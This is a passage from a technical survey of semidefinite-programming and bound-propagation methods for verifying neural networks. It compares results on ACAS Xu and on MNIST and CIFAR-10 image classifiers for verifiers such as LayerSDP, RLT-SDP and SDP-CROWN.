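| SDP with block coupling | IBP | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| SDP with block coupling | polytope propagation | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus propagation |
| NNV | its own | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN | its own | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA | its own | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |

Block coupling narrows y₁'s interval from 182.2 to 128.2, or by 30%. Better ranges narrow it further to 93.1, or by another 27%. For the other four outputs, coupling reduces the width by 28–30%, and better ranges reduce the remaining width by another 28–30%. Coupling accounts for about 60% of the total reduction in y₁'s width, but it was applied first, when there was more error to remove. Khalife and colleagues did not report results for polytope propagation without coupling in the final SDP, so the effect of better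 ranges alone is unclear.

Even the simplest SDP, with plain IBP ranges, gives an interval half as wide as α-CROWN's. This advantage must come from the quadratic constraints and the way the SDP combines them, not from better neuron ranges, since α-CROWN refines its ranges and IBP does not.

The widths measure how loose the bounds are but not where the intervals lie, so they do not show for how many networks a single SDP would prove that y₁ stays below 1500.

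Polytope propagation helps most in the deeper layers, where IBP has accumulated the most error. On average it makes the ranges 39.3% narrower at the fifth hidden layer and 61.9% narrower at the sixth. Much of the remaining width is error. When Khalife and colleagues added directions of the form ±y_i ± y_j, which bound sums and differences of two neurons, the reduction at the deepest layer reached 96–98%. The ranges behind the 93.1 figure are therefore roughly ten times wider at that layer than those the method can prove with the added directions. Khalife and colleagues do not give output widths or running times for this stronger version.

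The final SDP's average time rose slightly with narrower ranges, from 239 to 258 seconds, even though narrower ranges can make more neurons stable, which should speed it up. The number of unstable neurons in each version is not available, but the timing suggests that much of the gain came from narrower ranges at neurons that stayed unstable.

### What the better ranges cost

The 258 seconds exclude polytope propagation. Khalife and colleagues report that its average solver time per direction rises from 0.03 seconds at layer 1 to 14.2 seconds at layer 6, but they give no total. Bounding each of a layer's 50 neurons from above and below takes 100 SDPs, one per direction, and the singular vectors add 25 more. At 14.2 seconds each, layer 6 alone would take roughly 30 minutes.

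The total depends on the unreported times for layers 2 to 5. All six layers take about 42 minutes if the time per direction grows by a constant factor from layer to layer, or about 89 minutes if it grows by a constant amount, so a reasonable estimate is one hour of solver time per network. The true figure would be lower if many neurons are inactive, since inactive neurons need no directions, and about a fifth higher if each singular vector is bounded on both sides. Khalife and colleagues solved the independent SDPs within each layer in parallel, so the waiting time would have been shorter.

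Bounding all five outputs from above and below requires ten final SDPs. The total time is about 83 seconds with the exact ReLU constraints, 40 minutes with block coupling, and 43 minutes plus the estimated hour with better ranges. α-CROWN bounds a network's outputs in about 3 seconds.

One propagation serves all ten output bounds, so it takes an estimated 4 to 9 minutes per bound, compared with nearly 4 minutes for adding the block coupling. Tighter ranges thus bring a similar percentage gain in similar or somewhat more time. If only one bound is needed, as for property 1, all of the propagation time goes into that bound, and coupling is a much better use of time. Bounding the directions ±y_i ± y_j would take far longer. A layer of 50 neurons has 4,900 of them, and at 14.2 seconds each they would take an estimated 19 hours of solver time at layer 6 alone.

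Khalife and colleagues also used the improved ranges in α-CROWN, which made its output intervals about 33% narrower, a slightly larger relative gain than the 27% in the SDP. For y₁ this would mean a width of around 250, still well above the 182.2 that the simplest SDP achieved with IBP ranges. But α-CROWN adds only seconds to the time needed to compute the ranges, so using it is a way to benefit from them without solving the final SDPs.

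### Splitting the input set

Another way to tighten the ranges is to divide the input set into smaller boxes and analyze each one separately. A property holds on the whole set if it holds on every box. Branch and bound relies on this, splitting only the boxes that the verifier cannot yet decide. Smaller boxes give narrower ranges, which show that more neurons are always active or always inactive on a box. Once this is true of every neuron, the network is linear on that box and linear propagation gives exact bounds.

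In the two-input example, neuron 3 has the pre-activation x₁ − x₂ and is unstable on the whole box. Splitting both inputs at zero gives four pieces. The neuron is active where x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, inactive where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, and unstable on the other two pieces. Further splits shrink the unstable region, but some pieces will always straddle the line x₁ = x₂.

Hjort and Rezine (2026) avoid this problem in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* by cutting along the line where a neuron changes state. They illustrate the method with a small network that computes the larger of two inputs in [0, 1]. Linear bounds give an upper limit of 3/2 on its output, but the true maximum is 1. Repeatedly halving the range of the first input never proves the correct bound, because a neuron always remains unstable in one piece. A single diagonal cut fixes that neuron's state on each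 side and completes the proof.

The DCut tool needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, which splits one input at a time, on 94% of the ACAS Xu problems tested. On one instance of property 1, DCut verified 17,532 subproblems where ReluVal needed 621,592. However, DCut was faster on only about 12% of the problems, because it solves linear programs to find each cut. Stronger analysis of each subproblem reduces the number of subproblems, but it saves time overall only if the extra work per subproblem is small enough.

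This is a serious objection to combining splitting with polytope propagation, since an hour of solver time for each of thousands of pieces would be infeasible. Khalife and colleagues reply that the propagation can be run once, before any splitting. Every piece is a subset of the original input set, so the ranges remain valid on all of them, but they do not tighten as the pieces shrink. The next table shows this for s in the two-input example by comparing the lower bound from a new IBP pass on each box, the bound from evaluating the original linear function x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 + 2 on that box, and the original SDP bound.

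| Input box | New IBP pass | Original linear function | Original SDP bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ in [−1, 1], x₂ in [−1, 1] | −1 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| x₁ in [0, 1], x₂ in [−1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 |
| x₁ in [0, ½], x₂ in [−½, 0] | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 2 |

The SDP bound is the best of the three on the original box and the first piece, but the worst on the smallest box, where even IBP does better. Ranges computed once are therefore most useful near the start of the search, where they may prevent some splits.

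Verifiers based on linear propagation face a similar choice. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing implementations usually keep the hidden neurons' original ranges because recomputing them after every split takes too long. Its method stores the linear functions that bound each neuron and evaluates them again on a smaller input box, as in the third column of the table. For a network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full new propagation. The method also uses linear constraints that arise during the search to remove parts of the box that no longer matter. On some benchmarks, it reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%. The ranges from polytope propagation are pairs of numbers, not functions of the input, so they cannot be updated this way.

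With splitting, Khalife and colleagues proved properties 1, 3 and 4 for every network to which they apply. Properties 3 and 4 require that y₁ is not the smallest output, so at least one other output must be no larger than y₁. One could try to prove this for a particular output, but the right choice may vary from input to input. They therefore also describe a single SDP that looks for nonnegative weights λ₁ to λ₄, not all zero, such that

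λ₁(y₂ − y₁) + λ₂(y₃ − y₁) + λ₃(y₄ − y₁) + λ₄(y₅ − y₁) ≤ 0

for every input in the piece. If the sum is never positive, at least one difference with a positive weight must be zero or negative at each input, which is what the property requires.

### Comparison with complete verifiers

Given enough time, a complete verifier keeps splitting the problem until it proves the property or finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, for instance, combines α-CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds per ACAS Xu problem. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 problems, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. On the first 45 problems in the results, which appear to be property 1 on each network, α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds per problem, including about 6 seconds of start-up time.

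On this benchmark, faster tools leave no problems unsolved. α,β-CROWN takes about 2 seconds to settle a question that takes the strongest SDP 258 seconds, plus the propagation. Khalife and colleagues argue that long computations before deployment are justified for safety-critical systems, which would be a good reason to use their method if faster tools failed. They acknowledge that complete verifiers can find tighter or even exact output ranges given enough time, and present the SDP as a way to get sound bounds in a single pass.

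Tight bounds from a single pass are also a poor predictor of how many problems a tool can solve. In the comparison on property 1, NNV's intervals were about 11% narrower than α-CROWN's, yet NNV solved only 110 of the 186 competition problems. A verifier that splits a problem into smaller ones benefits more from fast bounds than from tight ones, because it can compute fast bounds many thousands of times.

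Input splitting works especially well on ACAS Xu because its networks have only five inputs. Halving the range of each one produces 32 boxes. A small 28 × 28 grayscale image has 784 inputs, and halving every range would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on the states of individual neurons, and tighter bounds before the first split help more there than on ACAS Xu.

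## Image classifiers and the lifted semidefinite relaxation

A year before DeepSDP appeared, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used an SDP to bound how far small changes to an image can alter a classifier's scores (*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, 2018). They applied it to networks for MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Their SDP searches for the worst case over an enlarged set of network values, which is the dual of DeepSDP's search for a proof of a bound. The worst-case form shows more directly what the neuron ranges contribute.

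### A matrix of products

As in DeepSDP, let the vector v stack the inputs, all post-activations and the number 1. The matrix P = vvᵀ then contains the product of every pair of entries. Write P[y²] for the entry that holds y times y, and P[y] for the one that holds y times 1. Any quadratic constraint on the network's values is linear in the entries of P. For a ReLU neuron, the three facts become

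P[y] ≥ 0, P[y] ≥ P[z] and P[y²] = P[yz].

The pre-activation z is a linear function of the previous layer, so P[z] and P[yz] are weighted sums of entries of P.

A matrix of the form vvᵀ has rank one, and keeping that constraint leaves the problem as hard as the original. Raghunathan and colleagues drop it and require only that the corner entry P[1] equal 1 and that P have no negative eigenvalue, which makes the problem an SDP. Its optimum is an upper bound on the wrong class's score minus the right class's score, so a negative optimum certifies the image against that class.

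The step from v to P is called lifting. Every matrix P that meets these two conditions contains the average pairwise products of the entries of some random vector whose last entry is always 1. The relaxation therefore lets the network's values be random and imposes the constraints only on average. A real run of the network is the special case in which the values are not random.

### The same bound from multipliers

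The argument that DeepSDP's d bounds the output also works when a lifted matrix P replaces a real vector v. The entrywise products of M_in + M_mid + M_out and P add up to at most zero, because M_in + M_mid + M_out has no positive eigenvalue and P has no negative one. P satisfies every constraint in M_in and M_mid, so, as before, the average of cᵀf(x) under P is at most d.

A multiplier proof thus covers every lifted matrix, including those that no input produces, so d cannot be less than the lifted maximum. Azuma and colleagues write DeepSDP as the dual of the lifted problem and show that the two optimal values are equal if both problems have optimal solutions and the set of optimal multipliers is bounded. On random networks, Fazlyab and colleagues obtained somewhat different bounds from the two methods, presumably because DeepSDP also used pair constraints.

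### One neuron in full

Neuron ranges enter the lifted problem as limits on the squared terms. For a value y in [a, b], the lifted version of the box constraint (y − a)(b − y) ≥ 0 is

P[y²] ≤ (a + b)P[y] − ab.

For a given average, this limits the average square and hence the variance. Raghunathan and colleagues computed the ranges by IBP.

Consider a single neuron whose pre-activation z lies in [l, u], and let m = P[z] be its average. The range gives P[z²] ≤ (l + u)m − lu. The equation P[y²] = P[yz] implies that the average of (y − z/2)² equals a quarter of P[z²]. Since an average cannot exceed the root of the average square, P[y] − m/2 is at most half the square root of P[z²]. Therefore

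P[y] ≤ m/2 + ½√((l + u)m − lu),

and the relaxation reaches this value when y − z/2 is constant.

For the range [−1, 5] and m = 2, the formula gives 1 + ½√13, or 2.80, although ReLU maps 2 to 2. To see where the excess comes from, let z be −1 or 5 with equal probability, so that z averages 2 and z² averages 13. Let y = z/2 + 1.80, which is 1.30 in the first case and 4.30 in the second. The product y(z − y) is then −3 in the first case and 3 in the second, so it averages to zero even though the ReLU equation y(z − y) = 0 fails in both cases.

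The same range supplies a better bound, CROWN's upper line

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for an unstable neuron. Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z it encloses the graph in a triangle, so the inequality is called the triangle cut. At z = 2 it gives 2.5. The square-root formula agrees with the cut at both ends of the range and curves above it in between, unless l = −u, when the two coincide. For one neuron, the cut is therefore never the looser of the two.

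The next table gives the largest permitted average of y when the average of z is 2. The first two ranges are from IBP and linear propagation for the second-layer neuron in the two-input example.

| Range of z | Lifted relaxation | With the triangle cut | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 5] | 2.80 | 2.50 | 2 |
| [0, 5] | 2.58 | 2 | 2 |
| [1, 5] | 2.32 | 2 | 2 |

Raising the lower end from −1 to 0 makes the neuron active, but this removes only about a quarter of the error without the cut, compared with all of it when the cut is included. For the range [1, 5] in the last row, the best multiplier proof from global constraints gave y − z ≤ 1/3. Setting m = 7/3 in the formula gives P[y] = 8/3, which exceeds m by exactly 1/3, so no other multipliers could have proved a tighter bound.

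### Where the matrix helps

If a linear program with triangle cuts is tighter for each neuron on its own, the SDP's advantage must come from how it combines neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons, y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). When both inputs range over [−1, 1], the true maximum of y₁ + y₂ is 2.

Each pre-activation has the range [−2, 2], so each triangle cut is y ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the two gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, and 3 is the best bound the linear program can give. In the lifted problem, the average squares of the two pre-activations add up to 2(P[x₁²] + P[x₂²]), which is at most 4, whereas the separate ranges would allow each average square to be 4. Using this joint limit in the single-neuron argument lowers the bound to 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

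The gap between the linear program's bound and the SDP's bound grows with the size of the layer. For a layer of m neurons with d inputs and random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear program's bound on the sum of the neurons is at least md/2. They also prove that, with high probability, the SDP's bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the linear program's bound grows as d² and the SDP's as d^1.5.

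Their experiments used three MNIST networks and let every pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two networks had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and had been trained to be certifiable by other methods, one by a bound on the network's gradient and the other by a linear program. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and had been trained only against attacks. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each method certified. The last row gives the share that survived a gradient-based attack, which is an upper limit on the share any valid method can certify.

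| Method | Trained with gradient bound | Trained with linear program | Trained against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted SDP | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Linear program | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| Gradient bound | 65% | 7% | – |
| Survived the attack | 85% | 82% | 91% |

The other two methods work only on networks trained for them, whereas the SDP works on all three. It took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. Without the range constraints at hidden layers, the SDP failed on more than 90% of images. That figure must be for the attack-trained network, the only one with several hidden layers.

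### Adding the triangle cuts

In 2021, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues added the triangle cuts to the lifted SDP in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*. They proved that the resulting verifier, LayerSDP, is at least as tight as both the lifted SDP and the linear program. LayerSDP also deletes inactive neurons and replaces the single large matrix with a smaller one for each pair of consecutive layers. These matrices must agree where they overlap. The split does not change the bound because each layer depends only on the one before it.

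The weakness of the single-neuron relaxation also appears in trained networks. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, Batten and colleagues found that the lifted SDP without cuts certified fewer images than the linear program at three perturbation sizes, and took longer. LayerSDP certified more images than the lifted SDP and ran about a hundred times faster.

The next table shows results on larger networks, with solver time per image. A "6 × 100" network has five hidden layers of 100 neurons and an output layer. Batten and colleagues did not report certified shares for the lifted SDP on these deeper networks. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio reported three of these shares in 2023 in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*. The lifted SDP's other shares come from the 2018 experiments, which used different test images.

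| Network | Survived the attack | LayerSDP | Lifted SDP without cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against attacks | 94% | 91% (160 s) | 82% (3,974 s) |
| Trained with linear program | 80% | 80% (12 s) | 80% (2,453 s) |
| Trained with gradient bound | 84% | 84% (3,392 s) | 80% (17,726 s) |
| 6 × 100 | 91% | 75% (545 s) | 52% (2,456 s) |
| 9 × 100 | 86% | 35% (470 s) | 22% (2,386 s) |
| 6 × 200 | 96% | 92% (2,133 s) | 76% (16,030 s) |

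LayerSDP certified 13 to 23 percentage points more of the images on the deeper networks, in less than a quarter of the time. Its lead over a linear program is harder to judge because the published results for the linear program differ. On the attack-trained network, Batten and colleagues report that the linear program certified 65% of images, while the 2023 paper reports 7%.

### Better ranges for the same verifier

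LayerSDP's ranges came from symbolic interval propagation, a form of linear bound propagation, so the table mixes the effect of the cuts with the effect of better ranges. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio separated these effects in their 2022 paper *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*. Their verifier RLT-SDP extends LayerSDP with products of linear constraints. For example, if y ≥ a and x ≥ b, then (y − a)(x − b) ≥ 0, which is linear in P and links neurons in neighbouring layers. The full set of products would be too large, so they add at most 20% of the products, starting with those that involve the largest weights. They report the share of images certified with ranges from IBP and from symbolic propagation.

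| Network | LayerSDP, IBP | LayerSDP, symbolic | RLT-SDP, IBP | RLT-SDP, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against attacks | 80% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| 6 × 100 | 60% | 75% | 82% | 90% |
| 9 × 100 | 22% | 35% | 56% | 70% |

Better ranges raised the share of inputs that RLT-SDP certified by 6 to 14 percentage points. Their effect on LayerSDP is harder to isolate, because its results with symbolic ranges come from the original paper's faster implementation. On a network with one hidden layer, where the two kinds of range should be the same, LayerSDP's results still differed by four percentage points.

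On the two deeper networks, the product constraints improved the results more than better ranges did, but they also took more time. With IBP ranges, they raised the average solver time from 1,900 to 3,297 seconds per image on the 6 × 100 network, and from 7,119 to 10,800 on the 9 × 100 network. Symbolic propagation requires very little extra computation because it solves no SDPs, whereas polytope propagation had to solve hundreds of them to improve the ranges on ACAS Xu.

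The SDP adds little on some networks. Lan and colleagues also tested two networks with about 1,000 neurons per layer that had been trained for tight interval and linear bounds. On one, RLT-SDP certified 82% of images, taking 5,883 seconds per image, while IBP alone certified 80%. On the other, RLT-SDP certified 26% and IBP alone certified 22%.

Complete verifiers were less dominant on these image networks than on ACAS Xu. Lan and colleagues' 2023 verifier, which adds further cuts and branch and bound to LayerSDP, certified 93% of images on the 6 × 200 network, compared with 84% for β-CROWN, a verifier based on linear bounds and splitting. The 2023 verifier took 3,875 seconds per image, while β-CROWN took 190. On the 9 × 100 network, β-CROWN was faster and certified 69% of images, compared with 47% for the 2023 verifier. β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor. Researchers have since added cutting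 planes to verifiers of its kind.

### Fixed neurons and singular matrices

Interior-point solvers, which handle most of these SDPs, approach the optimum through positive definite matrices (those with only positive eigenvalues). If no positive definite P satisfies the constraints, the problem has no strict interior, and the solver may stall or return a wrong value.

A neuron with a known state can cause this. If the neuron is inactive, its post-activation has the range [0, 0], so P[y²] is zero. Since P is positive semidefinite, this zero on the diagonal makes the whole row zero, so P is singular. If the neuron is active, the collapsed sector gives (y − z)² = 0. Since y − z is a linear function aᵀv, the lifted equation is aᵀPa = 0, which implies Pa = 0, so P is again singular. The triangle cut does not have this effect on an active neuron, because it makes only the averages of y and z equal,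 and the two can still differ from case to case.

In the multiplier form, the same difficulty makes a multiplier grow without limit. Let t = y − z, and try to prove t ≤ d from the equation t² = 0 alone. With the multiplier λ > 0,

d − t + λt² = λ(t − 1/(2λ))² + d − 1/(4λ).

The smallest provable d is therefore 1/(4λ). A multiplier of 25 proves t ≤ 0.01 and a multiplier of 2,500 proves t ≤ 0.0001, but no finite multiplier proves t ≤ 0. The problem has no optimal solution, which violates one of Azuma and colleagues' conditions for equal optimal values. Adding the linear equation y = z proves this particular bound, but P remains singular.

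Khalife and colleagues avoid the difficulty by substituting such neurons out. For the active neuron with range [1, 5], with z treated as the input, substitution leaves v = (z, 1), so P is a 2 × 2 matrix. The choice P[z] = 3 and P[z²] = 10 strictly satisfies the range constraint P[z²] ≤ 13, and P is positive definite because 10 > 3². The substitution loses no information, because the remaining entries already determined the removed ones.

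### Vanishing interiors in deep networks

Removing inactive neurons does not always restore a usable interior. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (June 2025), Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much interior remains as networks get deeper. For each problem, they computed the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue of P can take. A positive value means a strict interior exists.

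They trained networks with 2 to 16 layers of 20 neurons on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images, reduced to 5 × 5 pixels. They computed the ranges with α-CROWN, deleted the neurons these showed to be inactive, and used a solver with 512-bit arithmetic. On MNIST, the average value fell from 2 × 10⁻⁵ at two layers to 4 × 10⁻⁹ at eight, and was zero up to numerical error from ten layers on. The solver finished 98% of the problems at every depth up to eight layers, 18% at ten and none at sixteen.

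The theory only partly explains this. Ueda and colleagues prove that P is singular if a neuron's upper bound is zero, but their preprocessing had already removed those neurons. An inactive neuron that α-CROWN misses has a positive upper bound, so the proof does not apply to it. They also show that a neuron with very small weights and bias forces a small eigenvalue, though not necessarily a zero one.

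They conclude that networks from earlier verification papers lose their interiors too, regardless of training method. The evidence is weaker because they solved one problem for each of four networks. Two of the two-layer networks had values of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, higher than the average for the small two-layer networks they counted as having an interior.

Ueda and colleagues then tried five remedies:

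- ε-SDP lets P[y²] − P[yz] differ from zero by up to 0.01.
- LeakySDP replaces y ≥ 0 with y ≥ 0.01z and turns the ReLU equation into an inequality.
- D-Scale rescales the matrix using the neurons' upper bounds.
- W-Scale rescales each layer's weights so that no neuron has very small ones.
- B-Remove deletes the range constraints at all hidden layers and keeps those on the input.

They tested these methods on 350 problems with full-size MNIST images, 50 at each of seven depths, using a solver with ordinary precision. A problem counts as solved if the gap between the two dual values falls below 10⁻⁶, whether or not the image is certified. Every method solved all the problems at two and four layers and at least 98% at six.

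| Layers | ε-SDP | LeakySDP | D-Scale | W-Scale | B-Remove | LayerSDP | Lifted SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 82% | 88% | 88% | 100% | 82% | 98% |
| 10 | 100% | 4% | 8% | 8% | 100% | 2% | 14% |
| 12 | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main result is that its remedies solved 88% of the problems that existing methods could not. The table shows that this figure comes entirely from B-Remove. The lifted SDP failed on 144 of the 350 problems (41%), and B-Remove solved 127 of those. At eight layers, LayerSDP solved fewer problems than the lifted SDP, so the triangle cuts may have made the problem numerically harder while tightening the relaxation.

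Ueda and colleagues found that B-Remove gave only slightly looser bounds than LayerSDP, and concluded that the range constraints at hidden layers are harmful as well as unhelpful. But they compared the bounds only on problems that every method had solved. LayerSDP solved one problem on ten-layer networks and none on deeper ones, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about the deep networks for which they propose B-Remove.

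Their conclusion also conflicts with the 2018 experiment, in which removing the same constraints left more than 90% of images uncertified. That network was much wider, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons instead of 20. Ueda and colleagues also report the average change in the bound rather than the share of images certified, and a small average change can still affect whether images close to the threshold are certified. It is still unclear how much these constraints help for wide, deep networks.

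Even if B-Remove proves reliable, it eliminates only one use of the ranges. Ueda and colleagues still used the ranges to delete inactive neurons before solving each problem. They did not substitute out active neurons or test B-Remove together with triangle cuts.

Neuron ranges can also correct a bound when the solver satisfies the constraints only approximately. Ueda and colleagues avoided MOSEK, which the other experiments in this section used, because they found that it violated equations by about 10⁻⁶. Suppose rounding leaves DeepSDP's matrix with a largest eigenvalue of δ > 0 instead of at most zero. The quadratic form is then at most δ|v|², and the neuron ranges limit |v|². Raising d by half the maximum of δ|v|² over those ranges makes the bound valid again, as long as the multipliers have the right signs. This correction handles moderate numerical errors but does not make the SDP faster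 to solve. For networks too large for interior-point solvers, Chiu and colleagues instead build quadratic constraints into bound propagation.

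## Large networks: quadratic constraints inside bound propagation

The verifiers described so far first propagate ranges through the network and then solve an SDP that uses them. SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) reverses this order. A semidefinite argument, worked out once on paper, gives a formula for a better linear bound on a layer of ReLU neurons, and an ordinary propagation pass then uses that formula. Because the verifier never calls an SDP solver, it can handle networks with tens of thousands of neurons.

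### The smallest box around a ball

Most of the input sets above were boxes, in which each coordinate varies independently. SDP-CROWN is designed for Euclidean balls, which contain every input x with |x − x̂| ≤ ρ, where x̂ is the center and |·| is the length of a vector. In such a ball, if one pixel changes by the full ρ, no other pixel can change.

Bounding each neuron separately loses this dependence. The smallest box around a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners √n ρ from its centre. For a 28 × 28 image, that is 28 times the permitted distance. CROWN uses the ball when it minimizes a linear function of the inputs, where the minimum of cᵀx over the ball is cᵀx̂ − ρ|c|. But it chooses each neuron's bounding lines from that neuron's range alone, so the lines must remain valid even if every neuron is at the end of its range at once.

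Suppose two neurons receive the inputs z₁ and z₂ directly, and the input set is the unit disc. Since max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2,

y₁ + y₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2.

Each range is [−1, 1], so CROWN's upper lines replace the second term by 1. But on the disc, |z₁| + |z₂| is at most √2, so the second term is at most 0.71. The first term is also at most 0.71, so CROWN's bound is 1.71. The joint limit gives 1.41, which is the true maximum.

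With n such neurons and a ball of radius ρ, the joint limit reduces the constant term by a factor of √n, from nρ/2 to √n ρ/2. The linear term stays the same, so the whole bound improves by less, from (n + √n)ρ/2 to √n ρ. For 100 neurons, the whole bound shrinks by a factor of 5.5, while the constant term shrinks by a factor of 10.

### One multiplier for a whole layer

Now let a layer's pre-activations z lie in a ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ. For given weights c, SDP-CROWN needs a lower bound of the form

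cᵀy ≥ gᵀz + h.

It takes the slopes g from α-CROWN and looks for a larger constant h. Chiu and colleagues derive h from the dual of a small SDP, but the S-procedure gives the same result directly. Recall that p_i = y_i − z_i is nonnegative, like y_i, and that y_i p_i = 0, so z_i² = y_i² + p_i². Subtract the ball constraint ρ² − |z − ẑ|² ≥ 0, with multiplier λ/2, from cᵀy − gᵀz. What remains is the constant −(λ/2)(ρ² − |ẑ|²) plus one term for each neuron:

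(λ/2)(y_i² + p_i²) + (c_i − g_i − λẑ_i)y_i + (g_i + λẑ_i)p_i.

The smallest value of this term is −φ_i²/(2λ), where φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i, 0). Adding everything up gives

h = −½[λ(ρ² − |ẑ|²) + |φ|²/λ].

Every λ > 0 gives a valid bound, so gradient steps can tune λ together with α-CROWN's slopes. This adds only one parameter per layer.

If ẑ = 0, the best choice is λ = |φ|/ρ, which gives h = −ρ|φ|. For the same slopes, α-CROWN's constant is −ρ(|φ₁| + … + |φ_n|). The sum |φ₁| + … + |φ_n| is between |φ| and √n|φ|, so the new constant is up to √n times tighter. The factor is √n when all the φ_i have equal magnitude, and there is no gain when only one is nonzero. Chiu and colleagues prove that no larger h is valid for these slopes in the case of a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero.

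The next table uses the two neurons from earlier, with the centre of the disc moved. An upper bound on y₁ + y₂ corresponds to c = (−1, −1).

| Centre of the disc | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | SDP-CROWN with free slopes | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (½, ½) | 2.56 | 2.44 | 2.41 | 2.41 |

In the second row each neuron has the range [−½, 3/2], so CROWN's upper line has slope 0.75. SDP-CROWN keeps this slope and lowers the constant from 0.75 to 0.625. A slope of 0.71 would give the exact maximum, but α-CROWN does not supply it.

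Tighter neuron ranges can sometimes produce the same gain as SDP-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues analyze a small network that computes −|x₁ − x₂| on a disc of radius 1 around (1, 1). Bound propagation gives a lower bound of −2, and SDP-CROWN gives −√2, which is exact. The −2 depends on IBP ranges of [−2, 2] for the second-layer neurons. Linear propagation over the disc narrows these ranges to [−√2, √2], and ordinary CROWN lines then also give −√2.

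### Carrying the ball through the network

For each deeper layer, SDP-CROWN uses a separate ball centred on the pre-activations of the unperturbed input. Its radius is ρ times the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices up to that layer. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Since ReLU never increases the distance between two points, the ball contains every reachable pre-activation.

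The paper's printed formula for the centre multiplies the weight matrices together without applying ReLU between them, which can produce an invalid ball. For example, with two layers of weight 1, an input of −1 and a radius of ½, the formula places the second pre-activation within ½ of −1, but its value is always 0.

The product of the norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. In ordinary networks, this product can reach the hundreds, which makes the balls too large to be useful. Chiu and colleagues therefore retrained all their networks with a penalty on the spectral norm, aiming for a Lipschitz constant of about 1.

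### Results on networks with up to 65,000 neurons

The experiments used nine classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For six of the classifiers, the table shows the share of 200 test images that each method proved to be correctly classified throughout the ball, and the average time per image. β-CROWN had a limit of 300 seconds. The Lipschitz test uses only the product of the spectral norms. The neuron counts include inputs and outputs.

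| Network | Neurons | Radius | Survived attack | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 0% (17 s) | 16% (257 s) | 77.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (66 s) | 0% (307 s) | 77% |
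| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 5,650 | 24/255 | 47% | 42.5% (10 s) | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 35.5% (63 s) | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 0% (8.7 s) | 3% (193 s) | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% (47 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% |

On the largest network, which has 2.47 million parameters, SDP-CROWN raised the certified share from α-CROWN's 2.5% to 63.5% and took about 1.5 times as long. The Lipschitz test achieved most of this improvement, certifying 47.5%, and needed about a second to compute its constant. Across the nine networks, SDP-CROWN certified between 2.5 and 16.5 percentage points more than the Lipschitz test. Much of its lead over α-CROWN therefore comes from training that made spectral norms informative.

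That training also reduced accuracy. The fully connected network classified only 79% of unperturbed MNIST images correctly, whereas networks trained without the penalty can reach 98.5%.

### What the shortcut loses

Chiu and colleagues compared SDP-CROWN with a full SDP verifier, BM-Full, only on the smallest network, because BM-Full would have taken too long on the other eight. BM-Full certified 53% of the images, almost all of those on which the attack failed, while SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%. BM-Full took 0.3 hours per image, over 400 times as long as SDP-CROWN.

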